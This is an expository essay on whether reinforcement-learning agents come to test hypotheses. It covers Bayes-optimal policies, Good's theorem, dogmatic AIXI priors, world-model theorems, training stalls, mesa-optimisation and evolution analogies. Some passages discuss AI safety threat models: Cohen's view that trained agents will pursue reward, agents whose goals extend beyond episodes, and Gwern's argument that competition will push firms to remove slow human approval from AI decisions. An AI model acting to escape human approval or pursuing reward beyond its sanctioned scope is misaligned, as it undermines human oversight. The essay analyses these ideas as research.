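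Once the agent has reached $h$, nothing it does can change $\pi(h)$ or $m(h)$. The remaining sum is the expected future return under the posterior, which is what a Bayesian planner maximises. If a policy did worse than the planner after $h$, replacing only its behaviour after $h$ with the planner's would raise the average. The policy with the highest average must therefore do as well as the planner after every history it has any chance of reaching. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove the underlying identity for agents that discount rewards over an unlimited future.

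The result also covers exploration, because $V_\nu^\pi(h)$ includes any reward the agent gains by using later observations to choose better. For instance, in a mix of safe-or-unknown games, the policy with the highest average value makes the test exactly when the value of information exceeds the expected reward given up by testing.

But this is a property of the best policy, and many good policies lack it. In the mazes, always going left ignores the evidence and still earns three quarters of the best possible return. The result also doesn't constrain what the policy does in environments with zero weight. If the agent later enters mazes where the tone means the opposite, the policy that was best in training will be wrong four times out of five.

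### Free information, and information that costs something

The tone raises the agent's success rate from 60% to 80%. In 1967, I. J. Good published a theorem showing that free information can never make a rational agent expect to do worse. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, credits both Good and the statistician L. J. Savage with the result. The theorem concerns expected utility, where utility is a number for how good an outcome is. Reward can serve as utility here.

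The proof, as Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, sets it up, compares two situations. An agent can choose one of several acts now, or it can learn the answer to a question and then choose one of the same acts. If $P(e)$ is the probability of answer $e$, then

$$\sum_e P(e)\,\max_a EU(a\mid e)\;\ge\;\max_a \sum_e P(e)\,EU(a\mid e).$$

The agent on the left can pick a different act for each answer, while the agent on the right has to pick one act for all of them. The agent on the left could still pick the same act every time, so it can't do worse, and it does strictly better if some possible answer would change its choice.

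The theorem assumes that making the observation doesn't directly reduce the agent's utility or affect the events that decide whether an act succeeds. It also assumes that the agent updates by Bayes' rule and then chooses the act with the highest expected utility. Schwarz thinks Good's conclusion is plainly false without restrictions like these. For example, a card player who openly peeks at a face-down card may end up worse off if the opponent notices and folds. Good's original proof also assumes that the agent learns something for certain, but Graves extends it to evidence that only makes the agent more or less confident.

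The guarantee also applies to average performance. In 12 of the left-exit mazes, the tone sends the agent the wrong way, and the agent would have done better to ignore it.

The condition of Good's theorem that matters most for reinforcement learning is that information is free. Experiments usually take time or put reward at risk, and an agent can lose more by running a test than it gains from the result, as happened in the one-round game. The theorem is therefore a reason to use evidence that is already available, but not a reason to look for more.

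### Policies that no other policy beats everywhere

The averaging argument requires weights, but we can also compare policies without them, one environment at a time. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. The four simplest policies for the mazes compare as follows.

| Policy | Success when the exit is left | Success when the exit is right | Best when the chance of a left exit is |
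|---|---|---|---|
| Always go left | 100% | 0% | 80% or more |
| Follow the tone | 80% | 80% | between 20% and 80% |
| Always go right | 0% | 100% | 20% or less |
| Go against the tone | 20% | 20% | never |

Following the tone dominates going against it. No policy dominates any of the other three, and each of them is Bayes-optimal for some prior. The complete class theorem, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, generalises this pattern. Its simplest form assumes finitely many environments, observations and actions, a fixed horizon, and agents that may randomise. Under these conditions, any policy that no other policy dominates is Bayes-optimal for some prior.

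To see why, we can plot each policy as a point whose coordinates are its success rates in the two kinds of maze. Because agents may randomise between policies, the points fill a convex region. If nothing dominates a policy, its point lies on the region's upper-right edge. A straight line can touch the edge there with the whole region on one side, and the line's slope gives a prior under which the policy has the highest expected success rate. Infinite sets of environments require further technical conditions.

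If training removed every dominated policy, the agent's policy would be Bayes-optimal for some prior, but that prior might have little to do with the environments the agent encounters. For example, always going left is not dominated, but it is a poor policy if the exits are evenly divided between left and right.

Leike and Hutter prove that when an agent might face any environment a computer program could simulate, no policy dominates any other. For any two policies that eventually differ, there is an environment that always rewards the first and never rewards the second from the point where they differ. Success across many environments can therefore distinguish good policies from bad ones only if some environments count for more than others.

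### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that if an agent is good at a wide enough range of goals, its policy must contain accurate information about its environment. This holds even for a policy that acts as if it had beliefs without storing anything that looks like one.

The setting is a single environment with a finite number of states. The agent always sees the current state, it can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of moving between states never change. The agent receives a goal, which can be a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between several sequences. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine in a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

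The main assumption is that, for every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance, where $\delta$ is the failure rate. Richens and colleagues call this a regret bound because it limits how far the agent falls short of the best policy. They assume nothing about how the agent was built or trained, or whether its preferences are consistent.

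The proof uses bets to find out what the agent expects to happen. Suppose a researcher wants to know how likely a lever is to open a door. The researcher gives the agent the goal of pulling the lever 100 times and winning a bet on whether the door will open more than 20 times. The agent's first action commits it to one side of the bet. If each pull opens the door with probability 0.3, the door will open more than 20 times in about 98% of such trials, so a competent agent bets on "more than 20". If the threshold is 40 instead, it bets on "at most 40". By raising the threshold one step at a time, the researcher can find where the agent switches sides. This happens near 30, which gives an estimate of 0.3.

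The agent never states a probability, but its choices are enough to work one out. By repeating the procedure for each state, action and possible next state, the researcher can reconstruct the transition probabilities of the whole environment. If $P$ is a true probability and $\hat P$ is the estimate, the error satisfies

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a true probability of 0.3, the bound gives these maximum errors:

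| Failure rate $\delta$ | Goals up to depth 101 | Goals up to depth 1,001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.068 | 0.022 |
| 0.5 | 0.092 | 0.029 |
| 0.9 | 0.205 | 0.065 |

Long goals matter more than reliability. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals of depth 1,001 reveals slightly more than one that achieves nine tenths of it on goals of depth 101. The bound is much weaker for rare events, relative to their probability. If a transition has a probability of 0.001, the estimate recovered from an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 at depth 101 could be off by almost 0.005, nearly five times the probability itself, so the agent may know nothing useful about that transition.

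The original theorem covers only agents that never randomise. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends it to agents that do, as long as their failure rate is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that chose its bets by tossing a coin would always achieve at least half of the best possible success rate, so at higher failure rates an observer might learn nothing from the bets. Below the limit, the agent has to favour the better bet whenever the difference is large enough. If one bet succeeds with probability 0.6 and the other with 0.4, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must choose the better one at least 70% of the time. Cifuentes also extends the result to environments the agent can only partly observe.

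Richens and colleagues prove, however, that even a perfect policy for goals the agent must achieve with its very next step places no useful limit on any transition probability. If such an agent presses the red button to get into the next room, we can infer that red is at least as likely to work as blue. But it would press red whether the chances were 0.9 and 0.5 or 0.02 and 0.01. A myopic agent can therefore be optimal without its policy containing a world model.

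Richens and colleagues also tested their method on agents trained in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents learned from records of random behaviour, and those trained on more data could handle longer goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents mastered longer goals, at about the rate the theorem predicts. This suggests that good average performance across goals may be enough in practice, though the environment was tiny.

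The theorem supports the claim that general competence requires knowledge of how the world works. It is much less informative about hypothesis testing, because the agent faces many goals in one environment and could have learned everything about that environment beforehand. Richens and colleagues point out that they prove the policy contains a world model but don't prove that the agent uses it for planning.

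The theorems in both papers don't apply to the case that matters most for Cohen's argument, where the agent meets a fixed but unfamiliar environment and has to find out what it is like. Treating the environment's identity as a hidden part of the state doesn't solve this, because both papers require that the agent can get from any state to any other. An agent in a maze with a left exit can't move to a maze with a right exit.

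An earlier theorem by Richens and Tom Everitt comes closer. According to Richens and colleagues, it shows that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model, a model of which things affect which. They argue that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals in a familiar one. For example, an agent that knows two readings always change together can plan for any goal in its present environment. But if someone tampers with one reading, the agent also needs to know whether the other will change too.

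### Any behaviour is optimal for some reward

Holtman (2021) shows in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* that one can call any behaviour economically rational by choosing the reward to fit. For any policy $\pi$, Holtman defines a reward that equals 1 whenever the agent does what $\pi$ would do, and 0 otherwise. The policy $\pi$ maximises this reward, so it is perfectly rational by definition.

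Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised the same problem for coherence arguments. These typically start from an agent with circular preferences. If it will pay a penny to swap a banana for an apple, an apple for a cherry, and a cherry for a banana, a trader can take three pennies from it and leave it with the fruit it started with. Proponents conclude that a capable agent will avoid such losses and so act as if it maximises expected utility. Shah replied that every possible behaviour maximises some utility function, even a robot's random twitching. The conclusion therefore doesn't imply that the agent pursues goals in any ordinary sense.

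A reply on the forum LessWrong, *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but answers that a utility function is informative when it is much shorter than a list of everything the agent does. For example, knowing that an agent wants to win at chess lets us predict thousands of its moves, whereas a utility function for the twitching robot would have to list every twitch. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also resists Shah's conclusion, arguing that coherence at least pushes agents towards pursuing goals.

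The emptiness objection is decisive against anyone who watches an agent first and chooses its reward afterwards. It is weaker against the averaging result, because the developer fixes the reward and the mix of environments before training starts. In the mazes, a robot that moves left or right at random succeeds about 50 times out of 100, compared with 80 for the best policy, and describing its preferences differently would not improve its score. The return an agent collects is therefore a fixed standard for judging it, which coherence arguments lack.

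Richens and colleagues avoid the problem in a similar way. They note that one can often assign beliefs and a utility function to a policy that acts at random, even though it has learned nothing. In their theorem, they instead measure the agent's success in the real environment, so the probabilities they recover are facts about that environment.

### Priors that stop an agent from exploring

Even with a fixed reward, the prior can vary, and a bad enough prior can justify almost any behavior. Researchers have studied this most closely for AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI is Bayes-optimal under a prior that gives some weight to every environment a computer could simulate. No real computer could run AIXI exactly, so it is mainly used as a theoretical ideal.

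An agent like this does not end up acting optimally in every environment, even though its prior never rules out the truth. Leike and Hutter credit the computer scientist Laurent Orseau with proving this in 2010 and 2013. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a simple example of how exploration can end.

In their example, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action gives nothing at first, but may at some unknown time start giving a reward of 1 permanently. The agent assigns a probability of one half to this never happening and spreads the rest over the possible starting times, with earlier times more likely. Its discount factor is 0.9. At the start, trying the second action and returning to the safe one if it fails has an average value of 0.59 per step, compared with 0.5 for never trying it, so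 trying it is worthwhile.

Suppose the agent tries the second action at step 100 and gets no reward. The probability that this action will never give a reward rises to about 0.99. Another try would now be worth at most 0.46 per step, which is less than the safe 0.5, so the agent never tries again. If the second action starts rewarding the agent at step 101, the agent will miss half of the available reward from then on. Stopping was still the right choice given what the agent knew.

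Leike and Hutter construct an agent that never starts exploring. They choose an arbitrary policy and give most of the prior weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows that policy, but gives no reward after the first deviation. They call this a dogmatic prior. While the agent follows the policy, its observations are the same whether or not the penalty for deviating is real, so its belief in the penalty stays as strong as it was at the start.

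If the prior puts 99% of its weight on the threat and rewards lie between 0 and 1, deviating has an expected value of at most about 0.01 per step. An agent that expects 0.02 from obeying will therefore keep obeying, even if a different action would bring it 1. When the task is to predict a sequence of zeros and ones, such a prior can keep an agent on a policy that is right only a third of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof to a wider range of environment classes.

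In the prediction task, an agent with a one-step horizon escapes this trap because it ignores threats about the future, so it does better than a far-sighted agent. Leike and Hutter also point to environments where a patient Bayesian agent can always recover from its mistakes. In these environments, the Bayes-optimal policy eventually performs as well as possible if the agent's effective horizon grows without limit.

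Outside such cases, the choice of prior can entirely determine which policy is optimal. Leike and Hutter prove that, for an agent with a finite lifetime, every policy is the only optimal one under some prior. Calling an agent Bayes-optimal therefore says very little about it unless the prior is fixed independently of its behaviour. In the averaging result, the prior comes from the mix of training environments. An agent trained mostly in environments where unusual actions are penalised might rationally learn to avoid them, and continue to avoid them in a new environment where they are harmless.

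### The price of guaranteed success

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that AIXI's failures become less serious if designers add an exploration method such as Thompson sampling. Designers usually add exploration to achieve some form of asymptotic optimality, a guarantee that the agent will eventually do as well as it can from where it is, in any computable environment. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents Inq, an agent with a bounded horizon that achieves a strong version of this guarantee. Inq explores more often when it expects to learn more. The paper leaves open whether a more far-sighted agent could have the same guarantee.

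Cohen, Catt and Hutter show that the guarantee has a severe drawback, because an agent that has it must try everything over and over. Suppose the agent has jumped off a roof five times and got only bruises. There is a computable environment that matches all its experience so far, but in which the sixth jump brings the maximum reward forever. If the agent stopped jumping, it would fail in that environment, and the guarantee covers every computable environment. The same argument applies after any number of jumps.

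An agent can't survive indefinitely if each attempt carries at least some fixed chance of destroying it. With a 1% chance per attempt, it has less than a 1% chance of surviving 500 attempts. Under the theorem, any event either happens eventually or becomes impossible for the agent to bring about. When the event is the agent's destruction, Cohen and colleagues describe the agent as destroyed in the first case and "incapacitated" in the second, since an agent that can no longer even harm itself has lost most of its power to act.

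The proof assumes that the true environment offers no way to get nearly the maximum reward forever, because an agent that found one could stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues add that the result holds without this assumption for all the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time. They also prove a slightly weaker result for agents that only have to become optimal on average over time, a group that includes a form of Thompson sampling.

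Asymptotic optimality is a modest standard in one respect, because it requires only that an agent do as well as possible from its current position. An agent caught in an inescapable trap therefore meets it perfectly. Cohen and colleagues conclude that it seems reasonable for AIXI to be willing to stop exploring. One of them recalls that as a child he never tested whether he could fly by jumping from high enough, although this meant he could never be sure what he was missing.

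This affects what "long-run success in unfamiliar environments" can sensibly mean. An agent that succeeds in every possible environment would have to be reckless. One that succeeds on average can decline experiments that look too dangerous, but it will fail in environments where those experiments would have been worthwhile. Cohen's claim about advanced agents has to be about success on average, and what it claims depends on which environments are included in the average and how they are weighted.

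### Near-optimal policies, limited computation and training

Real agents will at best come close to the highest average return, and a policy can do so while behaving very badly in some situations. Suppose the return in each episode lies between 0 and 1, and a policy averages $\varepsilon$ less than the best one. After a history that it reaches with probability $q$, the policy can fall short of the Bayesian planner by as much as $\varepsilon/q$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the shortfall can't exceed 0.1 in a situation that comes up in one episode out of ten, but it can be as large as 1 in a situation that comes up once in a hundred episodes or less. High average return is therefore good evidence of sensible behaviour in common situations but almost none in rare ones, where an agent would most need to test its assumptions.

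The averaging argument is also harder to apply when computation is limited, because it relies on changing what a policy does after one history while leaving the rest of its behaviour alone. This usually isn't possible in a neural network, where the same parameters affect the responses to many histories. If a network has to treat two histories alike, its best response is a compromise that may differ from what a Bayesian planner would do after either one. The argument still establishes what a network with unlimited capacity would do, but not which compromises a limited network will make.

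An agent could in principle get close to the best return by memorising which actions to take. Leike and Hutter show that a policy can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's discounted return by storing AIXI's choices for a long enough initial period in a table, whatever it does afterwards. With ten possible observations per step, the table would need $10^{50}$ entries for the fiftieth step alone, so any physical agent that does well over long horizons must produce its actions from something far more compact. This might be a planning procedure, rules of thumb, or a mixture of both, and none of these theorems determines which.

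These results also leave out the training process. The averaging result describes the best policy but gives no reason to think training will reach it, and Richens and colleagues start from an agent that is already competent. Using the tone in the mazes is easy to learn, because even occasionally going right after a tone brings more reward straight away. A deliberate experiment is harder to discover through small improvements, because it increases reward only if the agent's later actions depend on the outcome. A policy that starts testing before it can use the results may get less reward than before, and training will then tend to remove the testing, even though it would have become useful later.

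## How a search over policies can find hypothesis testing without being told to

Even if the best policy in a varied mix of environments tests hypotheses, training still has to find it. One of the hosts of Hear This Idea suggested to Cohen that this might happen without anyone intending it. The host argued, and Cohen agreed, that if the agents that succeed in the long run are the ones that form hypotheses, and training selects for long-run success, then training should find such agents given enough "search power".

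Search power is how well a training process finds high-return policies in a large space of policies. Hubinger and colleagues measure a similar quantity in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining candidates. Narrowing a million policies to one takes about 20 bits.

### What the search needs

The search needs the conditions described earlier, including varied tasks, policies with memory, and a score that covers enough of the future for the benefits of a test to outweigh the reward lost by running it. The policies also need enough computation to choose a sensible next action from a history. Hubinger and colleagues note that memory also helps here, since a network that can store intermediate results can spread a long calculation over several steps.

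Training then repeatedly runs the current policy, measures the return, changes the policy slightly, and keeps changes that raise the return. A neural network's behaviour depends on many adjustable parameters. Gradient ascent estimates how a small change in each parameter would affect the return, then moves them all in the direction that increases it. Cohen described a cruder version, in which someone randomly mutates a policy until it collects a lot of reward. He accepted that early versions could do some damage if they acted in the real world, but he expected that the final policy would still have to work out, as it went along, what it needed to accomplish.

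Later in the interview, the host added that curious policies would win out over others, provided that training had enough time and actually explored them. A policy that investigates has an advantage only once the search has reached it, and the policies the search passes through on the way may have no advantage.

### Two habits that only pay together

In the ten-round game, the safe option gives 0.5 a round, and the unknown option has a 0.4 chance of always giving 1. Suppose training can adjust two probabilities. The agent tests the unknown option in round one with probability $p$. If the test gives 1, the agent stays with the unknown option for the other nine rounds with probability $q$. If the test fails, the agent always returns to the safe option.

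An agent that doesn't test collects 5. An agent that tests gets 0.4 on average in the first round and at least 4.5 in the other nine. If the option turns out to be good, staying with it adds another 4.5. This happens with probability $0.4q$, so it adds $1.8q$ on average. The expected return is therefore

$$5(1-p) + p(4.9 + 1.8q) = 5 + p(1.8q - 0.1).$$

| Tests the option? | Stays with it if it pays? | Expected return |
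|---|---|---|
| Never | Never | 5.0 |
| Always | Never | 4.9 |
| Never | Always | 5.0 |
| Always | Always | 6.7 |

Testing without using the result lowers the reward by 0.1, and being ready to use a result without ever testing leaves it unchanged. Adopting both habits raises the reward by 1.7, but a search that starts with neither and changes one at a time gets no improvement from its first step.

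### When training climbs and when it stalls

Gradient ascent follows the slope of the return in each direction. The slope for $q$ is $1.8p$, so training makes the agent more likely to use good results as long as it sometimes tests. The slope for $p$ is $1.8q - 0.1$, which is positive only if $q$ is above 1/18, or about 5.6%. Below that, training makes testing rarer, which also slows the growth of $q$.

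If training moves $p$ and $q$ directly, in proportion to their slopes, then $p^2 - (q - 1/18)^2$ stays constant. So when $q$ starts below 1/18, training reaches the good policy if the initial sum of $p$ and $q$ is more than 1/18, and stalls if it is less.

For example, if $p$ and $q$ both start at 4%, $p$ dips to about 3.7% before $q$ passes the threshold, and then both climb to 100%. If both start at 2%, $p$ falls to zero while $q$ is still 2.6%. The agent then never tests, both habits stop improving, and the return stays at 5.

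Neural networks usually compute probabilities with a formula that never reaches exactly zero, so training could in principle always recover, but the recovery may be far too slow. With the standard logistic formula and testing rare at first, a starting $q$ of 1% makes testing nearly twenty times rarer before it begins to recover. A starting $q$ of 0.1% makes testing more than twenty orders of magnitude rarer, so no real training run would ever include a test.

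Real training also has to estimate the slopes from a limited number of games. If $p$ and $q$ are both 2%, the agent tests the option, finds that it gives a reward and stays with it in only one game out of 6,250. That game brings a return of 10 instead of 5, so encountering one early by luck could push training in the right direction, but many small runs would never include one.

Several ordinary features of training make a stall less likely. Random exploration keeps the agent testing occasionally even when testing doesn't yet raise expected reward, so $q$ can keep growing until it does. Other tasks can teach the agent to stay with a good result even if it never tests by choice, for example if one game in ten begins with a forced try of the unknown option. A search by random mutation could also pick up the habit of staying by chance, since the habit doesn't lower expected reward, and testing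 would then raise expected reward immediately.

Selecting for success over more rounds also makes testing easier to find and more valuable once found. In a game of $T$ rounds, training starts to favour testing once $q$ exceeds $0.5/(T-1)$, which is 50% for two rounds, about 5.6% for ten, and 0.05% for a thousand.

But a test in this game takes only one action. If an experiment required ten particular actions in a row, with four choices at each step, an agent acting at random would complete it about once in a million attempts, and would still have to make good use of the result.

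### Learning to explore and learning to use the results

Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent on many related tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly. It comes closest to the setting Cohen describes and runs into the same difficulty. Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices*, call this a chicken-and-egg problem. In their example, a robot chef in an unfamiliar kitchen gains reward from looking for ingredients only if it can already cook with them, but it can't learn to cook until it finds them.

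The usual approach is to train the agent to explore and to use what it learns at the same time, with the final reward as the only signal. Liu and colleagues show how this goes wrong in a very small example. The agent has one practice round, in which a single action reveals which problem it faces, and one scored round, in which only one action brings reward. The problem determines which action that is.

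Early in training, the agent hasn't learned to use the revealed information, so it scores badly even after choosing the revealing action. Training then gives that action a low value and the agent avoids it, so it has few chances to learn to use the information. With ten actions and a 10% rate of random exploration, it takes the revealing action only about once in 100 practice rounds.

The problem also appeared in a larger task, in which the agent could learn where several buses went by riding them or by reading a map. After a million steps, two methods that trained everything together produced agents that simply walked to the goal and did no better than an agent that never explores. Liu and colleagues designed these tasks to be hard in this way because in many existing benchmarks, trying out one behaviour after another is the best way to explore. Their results show that the stall can happen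 in trained networks, but not how common it is.

Their own method, DREAM, trains the two skills separately. During training, each problem carries a label. One part of the system learns to solve the task directly from the label, and a penalty makes it discard details it doesn't need, such as the colour of the kitchen walls. Another part earns reward for actions that reveal the remaining details, such as where the ingredients are. A new problem has no useful label, so the agent has to explore to get the same information. In the ten-round game, this would be like teaching the agent to use good results before expecting it to look for them.

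In the small example, DREAM needs far fewer attempts than joint training, and its advantage grows exponentially with the length of the exploration. With ten actions, each extra step multiplies the advantage by about ten. Joint training can represent the same best policy and can learn it with enough attempts, but the number required may grow too fast for brute force to be practical.

Both sides could claim DREAM as support. Nobody had to specify which experiments it should run, and Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, its separate objectives lead to the same maximum return as the original one, so Cohen could reasonably count it as normal progress in reinforcement learning. But the designers added a reward for gathering information because the ordinary reward wasn't teaching the agent to gather it.

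### Cheap rules or learned planning

Some researchers expect training to find simple rules of thumb long before it finds anything like planning. In an online discussion about goal-directed AI, one participant asked whether model-free agents, which learn what to do without an explicit model of their environment, might already be searching over possible actions internally. Another didn't know, but suspected that the environments of the time were simple enough for rules of thumb, and that training would build those into the policy instead of turning it into a search algorithm. They thought this would change once environments became complex enough, but didn't trust their intuition about how complex that was.

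The same participant gave a reason why planning might not help even an agent capable of it. A learned model of the world tends to be accurate only for situations like those the agent has already experienced. An agent that searches the model for the best action may just find something familiar, or it may find a nonsensical action that the model mistakenly rates very highly. A planning procedure that emerged during training would have the same problem until its model became reliable.

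Hubinger and colleagues distinguish rules from planning by where the work of finding good actions happens. Training can do this work in advance by tuning heuristics, or it can produce a network that searches for good actions itself in each situation. A few simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so no search is needed. Chess and Go have too many positions to prepare for individually, and the best programs Hubinger and colleagues knew of ran a search that programmers had built in.

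They illustrate the trade-off with a toy model. Training has a total effort $P$ to spend on $N$ situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. Producing a network that can contribute $x$ units of its own search costs $f(x)$, and the remaining effort goes into heuristics, spread evenly over the situations. Each situation then receives

$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N} + x.$$

The learned search counts in full in every situation, while the tuned heuristics are divided among situations. To see how much this matters, suppose $P$ is 10,000 and $f(x) = x^2$.

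| Number of situations | Best amount of learned search | Effort per situation | Effort per situation from heuristics alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5,000.5 | 5,000 |
| 20 | 10 | 505 | 500 |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 100 | 5 |

Learned search adds almost nothing when there are two situations, but with 2,000 it does twenty times as much for each situation as heuristics could. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model makes many questionable assumptions. The most important one here is that no heuristic works in more than one situation, whereas many real heuristics work in many.

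Testing hypotheses can be a heuristic that takes little computation. In the video games with five possible goals, the best method was to rule out each goal that failed and keep the first one that won, which takes no planning. If training finds such heuristics first, this may be one of them.

In a mix of short and long games, an agent can gain much more from a crude rule of always testing than from planning when to test. Suppose half the training games last one round and half last ten, and the agent knows the length in advance. An agent that never tests averages a return of 2.75, one that always tests and uses the result averages 3.55, and one that tests only in the long games averages 3.6. Always testing adds 0.8, while learning to skip the test in short games adds only another 0.05, so training could easily find the first improvement and miss the second.

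How far training goes beyond such rules also depends on how strongly it favours speed and simplicity. Pressure for speed favours heuristics because search takes time, while pressure for simplicity may favour search because a general procedure can be shorter than a list of the actions it would choose. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a long maze, where directions for every turn might take more space than a method for solving any maze. Training that strongly favoured short programs might therefore find the general method even if it only ever used one maze.

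But training also has to be able to reach the search procedure. Hubinger and colleagues point out that gradient ascent and similar methods need a path along which performance mostly improves, and that a planner may be useless until much of it is in place. Two habits were enough to cause a stall in the ten-round game, and a planner has more parts than that. It needs a model of the environment, a way to generate plans, a way to evaluate them, and a connection from the evaluation to its actions.

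### Evolution as a test case

Evolution is the clearest example of selection producing agents that test hypotheses. It has no foresight, and nobody designed it to favour curiosity, yet it produced people, who investigate unfamiliar things and use what they learn to plan. Hubinger and colleagues use evolution as an illustration and, to some extent, as an existence proof, though they don't expect the analogy to hold up under close scrutiny.

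The example also shows that selection doesn't always lead to hypothesis testing. Plants have been under selection for hundreds of millions of years and still rely on comparatively simple responses. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that evolution can't tune a complicated fixed response to every environment a plant might meet, while an animal with a nervous system can work out a response on the spot. Even so, many organisms without nervous systems are very successful. Rohin Shah thinks evolution gives only weak evidence about AI. Humans are essentially one example, or a few if animals such as octopuses count, and all of them came from the same blind search.

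A host of the podcast Hear This Idea raised an objection from evolution that Turner also makes. Evolution selected people for reproductive fitness, but few consciously aim at it, so agents trained on reward may not pursue reward either.

Cohen replied that people are only fairly good at reproducing because evolution is a slow and rather dumb optimiser. He would expect more people to aim explicitly at fitness after many more generations. If that never happens, it will probably be because something irreversible happens first. He expects future training methods to be much faster than evolution at discarding policies that get less reward.

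His second reply was that evolution can test a trait only in real lives. Sperm banks are recent, so evolution has had little time to adapt people to a world where a man could have a great many descendants by donating. A training process with a learned model of the world could simulate such a world, estimate how different policies would do in it, and adjust them before the situation arose.

The first reply explains why people are badly adapted to modern conditions, but it doesn't show that faster selection would make them care about fitness itself. Evolution could also respond to contraception by strengthening people's desire for children. If that desire reliably led to more descendants, people who had it might do as well as people who calculated their genetic contribution, with much less effort.

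Cohen's second reply is stronger, because imagined situations can separate motives that lead to the same behaviour in ordinary life. Someone who only wants to raise children has no reason to donate to a sperm bank, whereas someone maximising descendants does. If training repeatedly included cases like this and scored behaviour by fitness, it would favour the maximiser.

This works only if the model generates the right cases and predicts their rewards correctly. A model of human life before modern medicine might never have produced the idea of a sperm bank. If a learned model is unreliable in unfamiliar situations, as the participant in the online discussion suspected, imagined training is least reliable in those situations, where it would be most useful. Cohen's assumption that future models will generalise well is plausible for very advanced agents but much less certain for earlier ones.

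This dispute matters as little for hypothesis testing as the one over the honest player, because people who don't care about their evolutionary fitness still investigate whether a berry is edible. Imagined training could, however, help with the stall in the ten-round game, because the agent could practise using the results of tests it hardly ever runs in reality.

### Who chooses what the search selects for

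Training selects for long-run success only if developers reward it. If they scored the agent on single rounds of the safe-or-unknown game, training would rightly remove testing, however powerful the search was. So the search-power view also depends on what developers want their agents to do.

The writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition will push developers from tools that only give people information towards agents, which act. One reason is that human approval is slow. If it takes up half the time in each trading decision, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed of the whole process. As the software gets faster, approval takes up a larger share of the time, so firms have a stronger incentive to remove it.

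Gwern's second reason is that acting helps a system learn. A system that can choose its own data can concentrate on examples it is uncertain about, while a passive one may see the same easy cases over and over. Gwern also argues that an agent can never be worse than a tool, because it can always match the tool by only giving answers, and it can do better when other actions help.

According to Gwern, this argument holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting and, as with any test, a horizon long enough for exploration to be worthwhile.

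A commenter who works in high-frequency trading agreed that limiting AI to giving advice is too restrictive, but said there are many options between that and an agent that freely optimises everything. The commenter said that trading programs act very autonomously, but their developers tightly limit which actions they can take. Commercial pressure for autonomy could therefore produce many agents that never need to run their own experiments.

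*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says AI companies are already trying to make their systems more agentic because users want this and it makes business sense.

Shah also thinks that developers will build goal-directed systems by default, because people can easily express what they want as goals and reinforcement learning is designed to achieve them. He is less convinced that they have to, because it may be enough for a person and an AI to be goal-directed together. For example, the person could decide each morning what to do, and the AI could plan only for that day. Shah warns that even one day of very powerful planning might be unsafe, but such an agent would have little reason to run tests whose benefits would come next year.

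He also doubted that ordinary training could easily select for success over very long periods. The straightforward way to train an AI chief executive would be to have it run companies from start to finish many times and reward good results. If each attempt lasted five years, a thousand attempts would take 5,000 years of company time. Training on shorter stretches might work if the agent could generalise from them to a whole career, but Shah didn't expect that generalisation. He wrote this before *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (2019), the next post in his series, so his description of agents as mostly repeating what worked in training is more than seven years old.

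Training usually divides an agent's experience into episodes and scores each one separately. A participant in the discussion of Shah's post argued that this should favour agents that care only about the current episode. An agent that spent an episode learning and making money to use later would get no training reward for doing that, so training would select against it. The same would apply to an experiment whose results were useful only in a later episode.

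But another participant doubted that the agent's aims would stop at the end of an episode. An agent that learns to pursue something that leads to reward may never learn that later instances of it don't count. Training would remove such an agent if its concern for later episodes reduced its return in the current one. If it did well in each episode and also cared about later ones, it would score the same as an agent that cared only about the current episode, and training would not favor either.

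## Evidence from networks trained in games and simulated worlds

The ten-round game shows that training can stall before an agent learns to test anything, but not how often this happens in real networks. To find out, researchers have trained networks in games and simulations where testing or planning brings more reward, without programming either behaviour. These networks have no prior training, so whatever they do well must come from the training tasks, the training method or the network's structure.

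### Slot machines with a known best strategy

Around 2016, Duan and colleagues and Wang and colleagues trained networks with memory on many related tasks. The networks received their own rewards as input and kept their memory when a task restarted. DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, credits this work with showing that a network's memory can carry out a learning algorithm. After training, the network's parameters stay fixed, but new observations keep changing its memory, which changes its actions.

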